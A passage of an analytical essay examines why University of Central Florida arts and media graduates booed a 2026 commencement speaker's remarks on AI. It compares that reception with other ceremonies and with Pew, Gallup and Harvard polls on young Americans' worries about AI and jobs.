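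Given this history, a UCF graduate can reasonably expect to find work of some kind, possibly in an occupation that doesn't exist yet, though an animator can't rely on it for a career in animation. If most workers wait as long for their share of the gains as Allen thinks they did in Britain, the graduate could be close to retirement before she sees much of hers.

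## Why this audience booed when others cheered

On May 10, 2026, two days after Caulfield spoke at UCF, Nvidia head Jensen Huang told Carnegie Mellon graduates that AI would "help solve problems once beyond our reach." Caulfield had said much the same in the optimistic part of her speech, but Huang seems to have been popular with his audience. Unless the two groups of graduates differed in some relevant way, a dislike of hopeful talk about AI can't be the whole reason for the booing at UCF.

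### Four ceremonies in three days

Carnegie Mellon awarded more than 5,800 degrees that Sunday, index.vn reports, and gave Huang an honorary doctorate. He won the audience over early by praising the university's place in the history of computing. The crowd cheered loudly when he said that AI had "started right here," according to Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee in The Royal Gazette.

Those cheers were for a compliment about the university's part in creating AI. A graduate could applaud that and still worry about finding work, so the cheers are not quite the opposite of the boos at UCF. Huang's advice was less flattering, that AI was "not likely to replace you, but someone using AI better than you might." Dave Lee mentions no booing in response.

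Scott Borchetta, the chief executive of Big Machine Records, gave similar advice at Middle Tennessee State University on May 9 but got a much worse reception. Graduates booed when he said, "AI is rewriting production as we sit here," and he told them, "Deal with it." Michigan Public reports that as the booing continued, he urged them to do something about it and called AI a tool that they should "make work" for themselves.

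He said "Deal with it" after the booing had started, so his bluntness can't have caused it, though it probably didn't help. A statement about his own industry, which he was well placed to make, set off the booing. He and Huang both told graduates to learn to use AI well, so the advice doesn't explain the different receptions either.

Marquette University also held its ceremony on May 9, and some graduates had opposed the speaker long before then. He was Chris Duffey, Adobe's global head of AI and agentic systems, who had used AI to "co-author" a business book. When Marquette announced him months earlier, one person on Instagram called the choice a slap in the face to "real authors, artists and writers." Students petitioned the university to find someone else. Kevin Conway, Marquette's communications director, told Dave Lee that the choice reflected the university's Jesuit mission to educate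 ethical leaders, and that Duffey's speech was about intelligence and insight more broadly, not AI.

The livestream picked up some mild booing as Duffey began, and a student gave him two thumbs down. Fortune reports that he told graduates innovation would show what can be done, "but only you can decide what should be done." There seems to be little in that for an opponent of AI to object to. Sami Wargo, the digital media graduate who had applied for about 30 jobs, joined the booing and thought the choice of speaker was "a little bit tone deaf" when AI was a growing threat to her class's jobs.

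Duffey's job alone was enough to turn people against him. Caulfield had no such reputation, and her audience listened for several minutes before she mentioned AI. Dislike of the speaker therefore explains part of the reaction at Marquette but much less of the reaction at UCF.

Mentioning AI can be enough to draw boos when AI has just caused a problem. At Glendale Community College in Arizona, also in May, a new AI system read out the wrong names as students crossed the stage and skipped some names. When the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, explained that an AI system was reading the names, the audience booed loudly. They might have booed any machine that got the names wrong, but AI was an especially unwelcome explanation that month.

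### Peter Lee and the engineers at UCF

The best comparison would keep the university the same and change only the field of study. UCF came close to arranging one when it scheduled Peter Lee of Microsoft to speak to the engineering and computer science graduates in the same arena at 7 p.m. on May 9, exactly a day after Caulfield's ceremony began.

There seems to be no published account of what Peter Lee said or how the graduates reacted. He had good reason to bring up AI, since his job is to use it to speed up scientific discovery, he co-wrote a book called *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, and he once headed computer science at Carnegie Mellon. At an earlier ceremony, he told public health graduates that AI tools gave them "new superpowers," according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Public Health's *Microsoft's Peter Lee cheers Pitt graduates, urges ethical, equitable AI*.

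The lack of coverage is weak evidence that the engineers did not loudly boo the Microsoft executive who spoke at UCF a day after Caulfield. By the following week, reporters were collecting examples of graduates booing AI, and they would probably have included him if he had been booed. Neither the Associated Press nor NPR did. But he may have said little about AI, in which case we could learn nothing about engineers' views from a quiet audience. UCF streamed the ceremony, so anyone with the recording could check what he said and how the audience reacted.

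A speech at the University of Florida offers a partial comparison. On May 1, a week before Caulfield's address, the Nvidia co-founder Chris Malachowsky spoke at a ceremony for the whole university. "You are not walking into the AI era empty-handed," he told graduates, according to the University of Florida's *Gator Engineer Alumnus inspires graduates*. The Associated Press and NPR do not list him among the speakers graduates booed. His audience, also at a large public university in Florida, may therefore have heard an optimistic speech about AI without much protest. Arts students were presumably present but would have been a minority, whereas almost everyone at Caulfield's ceremony was in the arts, humanities or media.

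### Earnings, distance and field of study

Dave Lee suggested that graduates' prospects might explain the contrast between UCF and Carnegie Mellon, since people who expect to do well have less to fear from change. Citing PayScale data, he wrote that Carnegie Mellon alumni typically earn more than $100,000 a year in the first five years after graduation, and UCF graduates about half that. He added that AI "could be coming for us all."

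The salary figures combine UCF's engineers with its animators, so they do not show what Caulfield's audience could expect to earn. Carnegie Mellon is known for both computer science and high salaries, and we can't tell from one ceremony which of the two made Huang popular.

Two later ceremonies at wealthy universities do not fit this explanation well. At Stanford in June, around 200 graduates walked out when Google's head, Sundar Pichai, was the speaker, according to an SFGate count reported by Fortune (2026). The activist group behind the walkout said that talk of "a dollar or rapidly expanding AI" no longer attracted students. At Harvard's Class Day, the comedian Ronny Chieng told students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI." General (2026), in *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard*, describes loud applause and notes that Silicon Valley companies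 still recruit heavily at Harvard.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The Stanford walkout was an organized protest, probably by a small share of the class, and students may applaud a comedian without sharing his politics. Both ceremonies also followed weeks of publicity about booing. Still, good prospects clearly did not make every student at these universities friendly toward AI.

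Jeff Shesol, a former speechwriter for Bill Clinton, blamed "a disconnect between the world the speakers inhabit" and the one graduates know they are entering. He told Dave Lee that speakers should not patronize graduates and should admit that the road ahead is hard. His firm has written commencement speeches for technology executives, so he has a professional interest in the idea that a better speech would help, but he also knows this kind of speech well.

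Caulfield fits his description. She talked for several minutes about Jeff Bezos and other famous people before telling graduates that change was exciting. Dillon Delaney thought the speech had nothing to do with him. He told the Orlando Sentinel that executives and ordinary people increasingly disagree about AI in everyday life. A Quinnipiac University poll in March found that only 5 percent of Americans thought people or organizations representing their interests were leading AI's development.

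A gap in wealth between speaker and graduates cannot explain why this audience booed when others cheered, though. Huang, who founded the world's most valuable public company, is much further from a new graduate's life than Caulfield, a vice president at an Orlando developer. Graduates at Arizona booed Schmidt even though he acknowledged their fears, roughly as Shesol recommends, but many had objected to him on other grounds.

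Graduates also cheered Steve Wozniak, another rich technologist and the co-founder of Apple. "You all have AI — actual intelligence," he told them at Grand Valley State University in Michigan. Mantella, who was sitting on the stage, remembers thousands of them cheering (*Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak's affirmation of humans over AI*, 2026). Wozniak praised the graduates themselves, while Huang praised his audience's university. Dave Lee also thought that graduates responded most sincerely to messages like that of the businessman Alan McKim, who told Northeastern graduates that their character would matter more than their code.

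The graduates booed Caulfield's remarks about AI even though she had praised theater, music and art as good for people's health a few minutes earlier. That praise may have been too far from what worried them. It was about the value of the arts, whereas Wozniak told the graduates at his ceremony that they had something AI lacked.

The third explanation is that arts and media students have the most to lose. Madison Fuentes raised this when she asked ClickOrlando why Caulfield would say such a thing to a room full of creatives, and FOX 35 Orlando also linked the boos to the graduates' creative careers. This explanation fits the early ceremonies fairly well. Borchetta was talking about making music, and some of the complaints at Marquette were on behalf of artists and writers. Carnegie Mellon also trains artists and actors, but many of Huang's listeners there had studied subjects in which people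 build AI.

Surveys do not show that humanities students worry most about AI. In October 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation asked college students whether AI's possible effects on jobs or industries had made them think about changing their major. The shares who had given it at least a fair amount of thought, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), were:

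| Field | Share |
|---|---|
| Vocational | 71% |
| Technology | 70% |
| Business | 54% |
| Humanities | 54% |
| Engineering | 52% |

In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026), humanities students were about as likely as engineering students to have reconsidered their majors because of AI, and less likely than technology students. Small differences between fields mean little, because the 3,801 students came from an opt-in online panel. Some students may also have reconsidered because AI offers new opportunities elsewhere. But if fear for one's career were enough to make an audience boo, technology graduates should have been among the first to do it.

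Programmers may have mixed feelings about AI that animators do not. A programmer can worry that AI will take junior programming jobs and still admire it as an achievement of her own field, perhaps one she hopes to work on. An illustrator is more likely to see generative AI as a competitor trained on the work of people like her. This difference seems to me too important to leave out when explaining the early ceremonies, though four audiences are far too few to prove that it mattered.

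It also has limits, because creative graduates were not the only ones who objected to AI. Schmidt's audience at Arizona came from across the university, and the best-known critic of his speech, Olivia Malone, was going to law school. Maggie Simmons, who studied molecular biology and Spanish and hopes to be a pediatrician, told NPR that she would have joined the booing. She objected to AI's effects on the planet and on minority communities as well as on jobs.

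### What representative polls found

The Orlando Sentinel reported that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That figure comes from a Pew survey conducted on June 9–15, 2025, almost a year before the ceremony, though the newspaper attributed it to a March survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). When Pew repeated the question on June 22–28, 2026, with 3,488 adults and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent felt both equally.

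The overall change is small, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a much larger one among adults under 30. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021.)

| Age | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
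| 50–64 | 41 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 56 | 59 |

Young adults used to be the least worried about AI, but they are now about as worried as most older adults. Caulfield might have been right to expect a friendlier audience of 22-year-olds in 2021. The latest survey came after the graduation season, so the publicity may have affected some answers, but concern among young adults had been rising for years. Among adults under 30, 73 percent thought AI would mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024.

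Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers people closer to the graduates' age. It surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between February 24 and March 4, before Caulfield's speech, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The share who said AI made them angry rose from 22 to 31 percent in a year, while excitement fell from 36 to 22 percent and hopefulness from 27 to 18. Anxiety held steady at 42 percent. The most common feeling was curiosity, at 49 percent.

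Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested that worse prospects for entry-level workers might be behind the anger, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Among young people with jobs, 48 percent thought the risks of AI at work outweighed its benefits, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Only 15 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

Harvard's Institute of Politics asked more directly about job prospects in its fall 2025 Youth Poll. Of the 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 surveyed, 59 percent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* The threat was major for 26 percent and minor for 33 percent. Fewer saw a threat from outsourcing (48 percent) or immigration (31 percent). Among college students, about 70 percent saw AI as a threat, according to the Associated Press. SAN's *Americans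 under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions* adds that 44 percent of those polled expected AI to reduce opportunities and 14 percent expected it to increase them.

Few young Americans seem to have had AI at the front of their minds, however. For the spring 2026 edition of Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service*, researchers asked 2,018 young adults between March 26 and April 3 which national issue concerned them most. Just 1 percent named jobs or unemployment, although 28 percent named some economic issue, and too few named AI for it to get its own category. A young person can be worried about AI without thinking about it much until someone brings it up at her graduation.

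Some of the worry probably goes beyond what AI has done so far. In August, 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 told pollsters that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), which reports the result, notes that research suggests fewer people have actually lost jobs to AI. People may not know why they lost a job, and many friends of the same person can each answer yes because of one job loss.

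News 6's Instagram poll, in which 88 percent chose "get it out of here," looks far more hostile than any of these. Some of the difference comes from the choices offered. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and about a third of adults under 30 did. Another 55 percent were more concerned and 11 percent more excited, so about 83 percent of those who took a side were more concerned. But being more concerned than excited is a much milder position than wanting to get rid of AI, and a self-selected poll can't measure how many young people hold the stronger view.

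The representative polls help explain how the booing could be so loud without most graduates taking part. If Caulfield's roughly 1,500 graduates had been typical of Gallup's sample, about 450 would have said AI made them angry, easily enough for loud booing. But by the same calculation, around 1,800 of Carnegie Mellon's 5,800 graduates would have been angry too, and they didn't drown out Huang. Either fewer of them felt that way or they kept it to themselves. The general mood made booing possible at many ceremonies, but it doesn't explain why it happened at one and not another.

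### Using AI and resenting it

In the same Gallup survey, 22 percent of young people used AI daily and another 29 percent weekly, almost unchanged from 2025. This regular use can coexist with growing anger at AI partly because the angriest people are often not the heaviest users. Among those who never used AI, 59 percent said it made them angry, compared with 18 percent of daily users.

More than a third of the angry people never use AI, and only about one in eight uses it every day, according to a rough estimate based on those figures and the size of each group. Anger among daily users did not rise significantly over the year, so most of the increase must have come from people who use AI less. Excitement among daily users did fall, by 18 points.

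This loosely fits what happened at Carnegie Mellon. Students in business, technology and engineering use AI most often, according to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026), so an audience with many of them would probably contain fewer angry people. People who dislike AI have good reason to avoid it, though, so the finding doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. Students who rarely or never used it most often gave ethical concerns as their reason.

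Some people use AI despite having misgivings about it, and Rogelberg (2026), in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, asked two researchers why. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies how students use AI, calls this cognitive dissonance, which means acting against one's own beliefs. Her students feared that AI would weaken their critical thinking but kept using it because "the cost of not using it felt higher to them." A student may wish that nobody used AI but still use it because she could otherwise fall behind classmates who finish their assignments in half the time. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence that students welcome AI.

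Jacob Shelley, who teaches health law at Western University in Canada, thinks students use AI, including to cheat, as a way to survive, and that they may resent it. He was convinced that many students in one of his classes had cheated on the final exam, after 8 percent got perfect multiple-choice scores and many struggled with the essays or wrote about things he hadn't taught. He put much of the blame on universities that had encouraged AI use, and on cuts in financial aid that leave students working part-time with too little time to study.

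American students' experience of the rules is more mixed than Shelley's criticism suggests. In the Lumina Foundation-Gallup survey, 57 percent used AI in their coursework at least weekly, but 42 percent said their school discouraged it and 11 percent said it was banned. Many had spent years using AI quietly, against their teachers' advice, because they thought they had to. Das thinks students feel a disconnect when technology executives then come to commencement and "cheerlead AI." Caulfield may have sounded like a technology executive to graduates who had been told not to use AI for their essays, though she was not one.
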